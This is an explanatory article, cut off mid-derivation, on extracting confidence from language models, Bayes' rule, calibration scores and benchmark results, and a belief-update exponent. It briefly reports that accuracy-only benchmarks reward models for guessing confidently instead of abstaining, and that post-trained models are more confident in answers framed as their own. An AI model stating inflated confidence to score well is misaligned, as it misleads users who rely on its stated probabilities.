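# Calibration, accuracy and belief-update exponents in language models

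## How language models state beliefs, and what Bayes' rule asks of them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. People ask these models questions that have no certain answer, such as questions about a diagnosis or an election, and often want a probability along with the answer.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient and gives a 20% probability that the patient has a certain infection. It then reads that a test came back positive, and gives 70%. The answer is accurate if the patient has the infection. The 70% figure is calibrated if about seven in ten of all the cases where the model gives that number turn out to be infections. Belief updating is correct if the model changed its probability by the right amount, given its starting point and the quality of the test.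 The standard for updating is Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability.

The questions require different data. One case is enough to mark an answer right or wrong. Measuring calibration takes many cases, because a single patient either has the infection or does not. Judging an update requires the model's probability for the same case before and after the evidence, along with a measure of how strong the evidence is. Measurements of both calibration and updating depend on how the researcher gets a probability from the model.

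### Reading a probability from a model

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the common methods for estimating a model's confidence into three groups: the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the confidence it states as a number, and how often it gives the same answer across repeated samples.

To generate text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so researchers record the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the letter should appear. These usually sum to less than 1, since some probability goes to tokens that are not answers, such as a space or the opening word of a sentence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*,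 therefore divide each letter's probability by the total for all four. If A has 0.42, B 0.12, C 0.04 and D 0.02, the total is 0.60 and the adjusted probability of A is 0.42/0.60, or 70%.

When an answer spans several tokens, researchers also need a rule for combining the token probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) study predictions of coin flips. Because some models split the word "tails" into two tokens, they multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens and then rescale so that the probabilities of the allowed outcomes sum to 1. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.60.

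Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, so the simplest way to get a probability from them is to ask for one. The prompt requests an answer and a probability, and the model generates "70%" in the same way as any other text. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring how far models give way to a user's opinion, sometimes requests a percentage once, with the randomness in the model's output turned off, and sometimes several times, with it on. It also uses a hypothetical question: if the model were asked ten times, how often would it call the statement true?

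The researcher can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street imagine asking a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. If it answers "David Fincher" 95 times, its measured confidence in that answer is 95%; if it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, its measured confidence in Fincher is 40%. Terranova and colleagues draw ten samples per question, so their measurements can only vary in steps of ten percentage points. With so few samples, the measurement is also imprecise. If an answer's long-run share is 70%, the standard error of its measured share is about 14 points with ten samples and about 5 points with 100.

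### Why the readings disagree

If the answer is one token long, the model gives it immediately, and the software draws tokens exactly in proportion to their probabilities, then the share of samples that answer A converges on the token probability of A as the number of samples grows. Much of the disagreement between token probabilities and sample shares arises because one of these conditions isn't met.

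The software need not sample answers in exact proportion to their probabilities. It can divide the network's raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers, which gives 84% and 16% after rescaling. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives 60% and 40%. At a temperature of zero, the likelier answer comes up every time, so its sample share is 100%. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.6, only the 70% answer remains, so it again comes up every time. Since the user picks these settings, Keeling and Street object that a sample share may reflect the user's choices more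 than anything in the model. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training (typically 1) with no tokens cut off.

Written reasoning can also make the readings differ. Many models produce a chain of reasoning before the answer. Suppose 70% of a model's chains lead to A and 30% to B, and by the end of each chain the model assigns 99% to the answer that chain reached. Repeated sampling then puts A at about 70%, while the token probability at the end of any one chain is 99% for the answer it reached. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty over the answers before any reasoning is fixed from uncertainty about an answer given the reasoning that led to it. The probability of the reply's first token is not a substitute for either because, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out, it does not measure the probability of the answer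 that follows the reasoning.

A more basic difficulty is that token probabilities attach to strings of text, whereas a belief concerns a state of affairs. When asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model may divide probability among "Yes", "yes" and "absolutely". Keeling and Street consider several rules for combining these numbers and find a fault in each. Counting only "Yes" leaves out its synonyms. Even with synonyms included, the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1, because irrelevant words take up some of the probability. Rescaling the two totals to sum to 1 ignores valid answers such as "probably" and "unsure", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". All these numbers can also change when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

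A language model computes every token probability conditional on the preceding text, so the same answer can have different probabilities in different contexts. Kim and Kang take an answer that a model has already given and measure its token probability in several contexts, including after the bare question and after the prompt that asked for a best guess with a probability. They conclude that there is no neutral context to use as a baseline, and advise choosing the context based on how the score will be used.

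A model produces a stated number such as "70%" by predicting text, and nothing in the network's design forces that number to match the probability of the answer beside it. Any match has to come from training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, distinguish describing a distribution from drawing from it. A model may correctly describe a population as split 70 to 30 on some question and still return the majority answer on nearly every call, giving a stated number of 70% but a sample share close to 100%.

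A report of a model's confidence, or of its updates, is therefore incomplete without the method used to extract them. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) list the extraction method among the conditions that may change their measure of how models respond to evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) scores updates in a network's internal representations separately from updates in its stated beliefs.

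These numbers may not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. Philosophers use the word "credence" for a degree of confidence that someone actually has, as a state of mind. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive, and they add that the usual methods might fail to track credences even if they exist. Most research on updating avoids this dispute. Atwell and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean only the probability estimates they elicit from a model. They call these estimates "behavioral commitments" and assume nothing about what lies behind them, because a model whose visible estimates do not follow Bayes' rule cannot support decisions well, however orderly its internal representations may be. Gupta and colleagues likewise ask whether a model's predictions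 behave in a Bayesian way, and expressly do not claim that the model is Bayesian. From here on, "belief" means a probability that someone has read from a model by a particular method.

### Bayes' rule in one example

In the example of the patient with the suspected infection, the 20% probability before the test is the prior. Suppose the test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the infection and 10% of people who do not. Among 100 patients like this one, 20 have the infection, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 80 who do not have it, 8 test positive. So 18 of the 26 positive results are correct, which gives a posterior, the probability after the evidence, of about 69%. The model in the example moved from 20% to 70%, which almost exactly matches Bayes' rule.

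In symbols, with H for the hypothesis that the patient has the infection, E for the positive test, and a vertical bar for "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Here that is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.18/0.26. Statisticians call P(E | H) and P(E | not H) likelihoods. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For this test it is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

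The calculation becomes shorter in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p), so a prior of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, 2.25/3.25, which is 69% as before. In this form, the starting point and the strength of the evidence are separate factors. A much less sensitive test, positive for 45% of people with the infection and 5% of people without it, has the same ratio of 9, so it also raises the probability from 20% to 69%.

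Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and with natural logarithms the example reads:

−1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81

The prior odds of 0.25 have a logarithm of −1.39, the likelihood ratio of 9 has a logarithm of 2.20, and 0.81 is the logarithm of 2.25. A probability of 50% sits at zero on this scale, with likelier hypotheses above it and less likely ones below. As the online guide Arbital's *Bayes' rule* stresses, evidence of a given strength covers the same distance on the log-odds scale wherever the prior stands. The distance in percentage points varies a great deal:

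| Prior | Prior log-odds | Log-odds after evidence with ratio 9 | Posterior | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −2.40 | 8% | 7 |
| 20% | −1.39 | 0.81 | 69% | 49 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 40 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.58 | 97% | 17 |

Both models applied the same evidence correctly, but judging their updates by percentage points would suggest that the model with a prior of 20% responded almost seven times as strongly as the one with a prior of 1%.

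On the log-odds scale, probabilities of 0% and 100% lie at minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move a belief away from them. This is a practical problem when studying language models, because a model can easily state "100%", and ten identical answers out of ten also give a sample share of 100%. Rounding also causes problems near 0% and 100%. The distance from 99% to 99.9% is 2.31 in log-odds, slightly more than the entire effect of the positive test, and a model that states only whole percentages cannot express it.

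With more than two possible answers, Bayes' rule multiplies each answer's prior by the probability of the evidence if that answer is true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a multiple-choice question has priors of 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% each for C and D, and the evidence is nine times as probable under A as under any of the others. The products are in the ratio 1.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.2. A rises to 69%, as in the two-way case, and B falls to 15% but remains twice as probable as C.

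By this standard, a model can update too little or too much. If it had moved from 20% to only 50%, its log-odds would have risen by 1.39 instead of the 2.20 the evidence justified, which is under-updating. A move to 90% would have raised them by 3.58, which is over-updating. Both judgments require a likelihood ratio, and outside textbook cases like the medical test, someone has to supply it. Atwell and colleagues ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, so they compare the model's update with its own estimates. Farmer and colleagues use a fixed procedure of their own to assign a numerical weight to each candidate answer, so they compare the update with the researchers' assessment of the evidence.

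Bayes' rule also doesn't specify the prior. A second model might have started at 60% for the same patient, and its odds would then have risen from 1.5 to 13.5 and its probability to 93%. Both models would have updated exactly as the rule requires, but at most one of their final probabilities, 69% and 93%, can match the share of such patients who have the infection.

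## Accuracy and calibration

To judge between posteriors such as 69% and 93%, a researcher needs many answers, each with a probability and a verdict of right or wrong. Accuracy uses only the verdicts. If zᵢ is 1 when answer i is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then over N answers

accuracy = (1/N) Σ zᵢ

Calibration compares the verdicts with the probabilities. Let C be the model's confidence in an answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is correct. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence c that it gives,

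P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

Calibration in this sense is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its stated confidence to tell which answers are wrong.

### How to score a probability

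Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the expected value of |P(Z = 1 | C) − C|. In a finite sample, few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |accₘ − confₘ|

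where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is the share of them that are correct and confₘ is their mean confidence. A perfect score is 0. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so many studies also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. ECE is never smaller than the size of that difference, and equals it when every bin errs in the same direction.

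The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. For yes-or-no events with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 for yes, 0 for no), it is the mean squared error:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who states 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Log loss instead averages the negative logarithm of the probability that each forecast gave to the actual outcome:

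log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. The penalty for forecasting 95% for something that doesn't happen is 0.90 under the Brier score and 3.0 under log loss. At 99.9% the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9, and at 100% log loss is infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold. Suppose someone believes an event has probability q but states p. Their expected Brier score is

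q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q. Average absolute error looks similar but is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% would expect an error of 0.42 from stating 70% and only 0.30 from stating 100%. Accuracy doesn't reward honest confidence either, because a model scores the same whether it puts 51% or 99% on its top answer. A model can also bring its ECE to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, regardless of what it knows about each one.

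In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that group k has nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, and the event happens in a share oₖ of them. With o as the share of all events that happen,

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

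Reliability measures miscalibration, so low values are good despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. A good Brier score therefore does not prove good calibration. Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that proper scores reward calibration together with sharpness, the tendency to give probabilities far from the average.

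### Three forecasters

Three hypothetical forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. A always gives yes a probability of 50% and picks an answer arbitrarily. B gives yes either 95% or 5%, and C gives it either 80% or 20%. The answer that B or C favours is right 80% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
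|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B (95% or 5%) | 80% | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.640 |
| C (80% or 20%) | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.500 |

B's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. Murphy's partition gives the same score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25. The uncertainty term is 0.25 for every forecaster.

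Accuracy and calibration vary independently here. A and C are both perfectly calibrated but differ by 30 points in accuracy, while B and C are equally accurate but only C is calibrated. B has a better Brier score than A despite worse calibration, because the information in its answers improves the score by 0.09 and its overconfidence worsens it by only 0.0225. The overconfidence still matters to anyone who relies on B's stated 95% and plans for one error in twenty, since B makes four in twenty.

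The result depends on how overconfident B is. If B gave 99% and 1% with the same accuracy, its Brier score would be 0.196, still better than A's, but its log loss would be 0.929, worse than A's 0.693. Two proper scoring rules can therefore rank the same forecasters differently.

B is easy to recalibrate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods for recalibrating a trained model, including temperature scaling, which uses the same division by T that controls sampling. A researcher finds the T that gives the best log loss on questions with known answers, then applies it to new ones. Dividing B's log-odds by 2.12 turns 95% into 80% and 5% into 20%, which makes B identical to C without changing any of its answers. Rescaling can't turn A into C, because A gives the same probability for every question.

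In most studies of language models, the event is "this answer is correct" instead of "the answer is yes". The Brier scores of B and C stay the same, but the partition changes. B now gives 95% every time, so its resolution is 0. Its uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Resolution then measures whether confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The related measure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. B and C both score 0.5, the same as chance.

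### Where expected calibration error fails

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 72% confidence and gets 41 of them right, then gives 50 at 78% and gets 34 right. Its accuracy is 82% on the first batch and 68% on the second, so it is ten points underconfident on the first and ten points overconfident on the second. If the confidence bins are five points wide, the batches fall into different bins and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. If the bins are ten points wide, all 100 answers share one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and the ECE is 0.

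Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins and adds a smoothed measure that avoids sharp boundaries. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adds an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100% confidence. Because bins differ between papers, their ECEs are only roughly comparable.

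ECE calculated over all questions together misses errors that cancel at the same stated probability, even with narrow bins or smoothing. For example, a model might state 75% confidence in every answer to a set of history and arithmetic questions, but get 95% of the history questions and 55% of the arithmetic questions right. If the set has equal numbers of each, 75% of the answers are correct overall and the ECE is 0. Only calculating ECE separately for each subject would reveal the errors. Errors can cancel across kinds of evidence in the same way.

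Small samples cause the opposite problem, because ECE counts random variation as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model might answer 200 questions, with 20 answers at 5% confidence, 20 at 15% and so on up to 95%. The share of correct answers in each group will differ from the stated confidence by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ECE takes their absolute values. The expected ECE is about 0.07, falling to about 0.02 with 2,000 questions. Narrower bins reduce cancellation within each bin but contain fewer answers, which makes this bias worse.

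### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Most of the available figures come from outside researchers. Those that follow all use stated confidence, so they don't show how well calibrated the same models' token probabilities are.

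Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, where mean accuracy was 58.6%. On easier questions, which tested science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

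Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It may arise simply because confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little when questions become harder and rises too little when they become easier. The pattern limits temperature scaling, because a single T that lowers confidence enough for the hard questions worsens the underconfidence on the easy ones.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, avoids most of the usual noise in the measurement because Michael and colleagues calculate the true probabilities from official US life tables instead of estimating them from a limited number of right and wrong answers. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. On the one-year version, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while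 the true probability was 9.6%. Over all versions, Claude Haiku 3 had the worst ECE, at 0.267, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best, at 0.025, although their scores were almost the same, at 53.0% and 53.8%. The maximum possible score was 56.8%.

ConfidenceBench covers newer models but has only 200 questions. They test spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Across 15 models, Brier scores ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, is not the best calibrated. The evidence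 for this is thin, because its Brier score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals and the Brier score isn't a pure measure of calibration.

The one human volunteer was right on 70.5% of the questions and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost level with the best models. Someone with the same accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence for every answer would score 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208, so the volunteer's varying confidence improved the score by 0.103. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the constant-confidence score is 0.143, and varying confidence improved it by only 0.040. The two Brier scores are similar, but the model reached its score mostly by being right more often, and the volunteer by being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

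The longest public record comes from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very difficult questions that the company assembled with the Center for AI Safety. It gives a root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the exam first came out, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. Scale AI (2025) found significantly lower errors when it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that April. On the leaderboard in late 2026, the most accurate model with a published calibration error is right 54.8% of the time and has an error of 39. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is right 46.4% of the time and has an error of 51, while another model is right 46.5% of the time and has an error of 20. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1%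 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't give its calibration error.

These errors are large partly because the exam's organisers accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models got them wrong, which selects for the conditions that produce overconfidence. Mistakes in the answer key also increase the errors, since a model that is confident and right is then scored as confident and wrong. Scale Labs notes that the Center for AI Safety has spent the past year correcting the questions. A calibration figure for one set of questions can't be carried over to another. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench, whereas its successor Opus 4.7 has a calibration error of 47 on Humanity's Last Exam.

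Mathematics research gives a more extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. Removing problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled nine (10.3%), with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had stated 50% every time.

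Murphy's partition, applied to the five confidence bands that Khaitan and colleagues report, splits that score into reliability (about 0.267) minus resolution (0.010) plus uncertainty (0.093), which gives 0.350. Nearly all the avoidable error is miscalibration. The model's confidence was still useful for ranking problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Part of the overconfidence follows from the design, because a list of problems that a model rates as solvable will include many for which its confidence is too high.

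### What post-training does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the quantity it minimises there is a form of log loss. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, write it as the average over a text of

log [1 / P(next word | preceding words)]

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network does best on it by giving each possible next word a probability equal to how often that word follows. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that minimising this loss leads to calibration, and tests in which pretrained models showed related forms of calibration.

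A model that is calibrated at this stage can still make false statements. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the whole calendar, giving each date perhaps 1 in 365. When asked to complete a sentence stating the birthday, it still produces a date, which has about that chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that the rate of such inventions should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A model that predicts the next word well can also behave badly over longer passages. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was effectively choosing between 23.7 words at each step when it read human text, and that this number rose to 61.2 when it wrote at length.

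Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good replies, and often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that models can express calibrated confidence when given a suitable prompt. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented the effect of RLHF on calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for their statement that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Also in 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF can state confidence in words or numbers that is more reliable than their token probabilities, so the measured harm depends on which of the two a researcher uses.

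Kalai and colleagues argue that some loss of calibration is desirable, if calibration means matching the frequencies of the text a model was pretrained on. In that text, a sentence about someone's birth usually continues with a date. Replying "I don't know" departs from those frequencies but makes for a better assistant. They object to how developers score models afterwards. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

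To test this incentive, Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which would lower its score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. A model can follow that rule only if its confidence is well calibrated around the threshold.

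More recent evidence doesn't support a general rule that post-training ruins calibration. On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. Many of these models differ in size and age, but DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its chat model V3 from the same pretrained network. R1's ECE was 0.031 and V3's was 0.124, so R1's post-training, with the longer reasoning it produces, was associated with much better calibration. Reasoning at the time of answering probably accounts for some of the gap. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one without retraining, although the high setting brought no further gain (0.121).

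Some effects of post-training remain harmful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 experiment by their own group in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that computes rewards from differences in the model's own token-level confidence, without human labels. On arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, the method improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and models that started out poorly calibrated improved substantially in both.

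## The belief-update exponent

If a model raises its probability that a patient has a disease from 20% to 60% after a positive test, and Bayes' rule gives 69%, the belief-update exponent expresses the gap between 60% and 69% as a power. Accuracy and calibration don't show whether the model updated correctly, because neither uses the probability it gave before it saw the evidence.

### One exponent for the prior and the evidence

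Bayes' rule multiplies each answer's prior by the evidence for that answer. Farmer and colleagues describe what language models do by raising this product to a power α:

posterior of answer i ∝ (prior of i × evidence for i)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. The evidence for an answer is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is true, or any set of numbers in the same ratios. Because α applies to the prior and the evidence together, it is called the joint exponent here, and at α = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. With two possible answers, it becomes

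posterior log-odds = α × (prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio)

Multiplying the patient's prior odds of 0.25 by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives 2.25. A joint exponent of 0.5 takes the square root of this, giving odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. With an exponent of 1.16, the value Farmer and colleagues emphasise in the first version of their study, the odds are 2.56 and the probability is 72%.

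It is tempting to read an exponent above 1 as over-updating and one below 1 as under-updating. That works for this patient but not for every prior, because α also acts on the prior. The table applies the same test result to four different priors:

| Prior | Bayes' rule (α = 1) | α = 0.5 | α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 23% | 6% |
| 20% | 69% | 60% | 72% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 93% | 99.7% |

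At a prior of 1%, the model with an exponent of 0.5 over-updates and the model with an exponent of 1.16 under-updates. At a prior of 95%, a positive test lowers the first model's estimate of the probability that the patient has the infection. That model would also move from 20% to 33% after a test with a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no evidence.

With two answers, a joint exponent between 0 and 1 moves the Bayesian posterior towards 50%, and one above 1 moves it away from 50%, whichever answer the evidence favours. α therefore measures how extreme the model's posterior is relative to the Bayesian one. Farmer and colleagues describe it less exactly, as how much a model's probabilities change in response to evidence, relative to Bayes' rule. An exponent above 1 means over-updating only when the Bayesian posterior is on the side of 50% that the evidence favours.

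### Why a joint exponent keeps the top answer

Updating with any exponent α above 0 gives the same ranking of answers as Bayes' rule, and so the same top answer. Let w be the product of prior and evidence for each answer. If Bayes' rule ranks answer A above answer B, then w(A) > w(B). Raising two positive numbers to the same positive power keeps them in order, so w(A)^α > w(B)^α. Rescaling divides every answer's result by the same total, which doesn't change the order either.

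In the earlier four-option question, Bayes' rule gave A 69% and B 15%. With a joint exponent of 0.5, A has 47% and B has 22%, so A is still first and B second. Any positive joint exponent keeps the answers in the same order, so the model is exactly as accurate as a Bayesian model with the same priors and evidence. An exponent of 0 would make all the answers equally probable, and a negative one would reverse their order.

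The proof assumes that the model gives its top answer. If the model instead samples an answer from its probabilities, an exponent of 0.5 makes it answer "infection" for this patient 60% of the time rather than 69%. The proof also covers only the ranking of answers within one question. Suppose the Bayesian posteriors are 50%, 49% and 1% on one question and 48%, 26% and 26% on another. A joint exponent of 2 changes the model's confidence in its top answer from 50% to 51% on the first question and from 48% to 63% on the second, so the second now ranks higher. A joint exponent can therefore change measures such as AUROC, which compare confidence across questions, although this cannot happen if every question has only two answers.

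A joint exponent is the same operation as temperature scaling. The Bayesian posterior of an answer is w/W, where W is the sum of w over all the answers. Raising this to the power α gives w^α/W^α. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the results are rescaled. Raising the product to a power is thus equivalent to raising the finished Bayesian posterior to that power. Temperature scaling raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so

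α = 1/T

An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 2, and an exponent of 1.16 to a temperature of 0.86. Dividing forecaster B's log-odds by 2.12, as in the previous section, is the same as applying a joint exponent of 0.47. A researcher who knows a model's joint exponent can undo it. If the exponent is 0.5, squaring the model's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns 60% back into 69%.

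The equivalence holds when the temperature affects only the posterior. If a researcher estimates both the prior and the posterior from samples at temperature 2, a perfectly Bayesian model appears to move from 33% to 60% instead of from 20% to 69%. The temperature halves both log-odds, so their difference is half the log likelihood ratio. The model seems to give full weight to its prior and half weight to the evidence, which a single exponent cannot describe.

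### Separate exponents and the trust ratio

The more general form has a prior exponent γ and an evidence exponent β:

posterior of answer i ∝ (prior of i)^γ × (evidence for i)^β

With two answers, this is

posterior log-odds = γ × prior log-odds + β × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. When the two are equal, they reduce to a single joint exponent. Suppose the model judging whether the patient is infected has a prior exponent of 1 and an evidence exponent of 0.5. It treats the likelihood ratio of 9 as 3, so its posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. Its top answer is now that the patient does not have the infection, which no positive joint exponent could have produced. If the prior and the test's error rates are correct, 69% of such patients have the infection, so a model that answers "no infection" for all of them is right only 31% of the time.

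Farmer and colleagues also use a trust ratio, τ, which is the evidence exponent divided by the prior exponent. It has a simple role when the prior exponent is positive, because the two-exponent form can be rewritten as

prior^γ × evidence^β = (prior × evidence^τ)^γ

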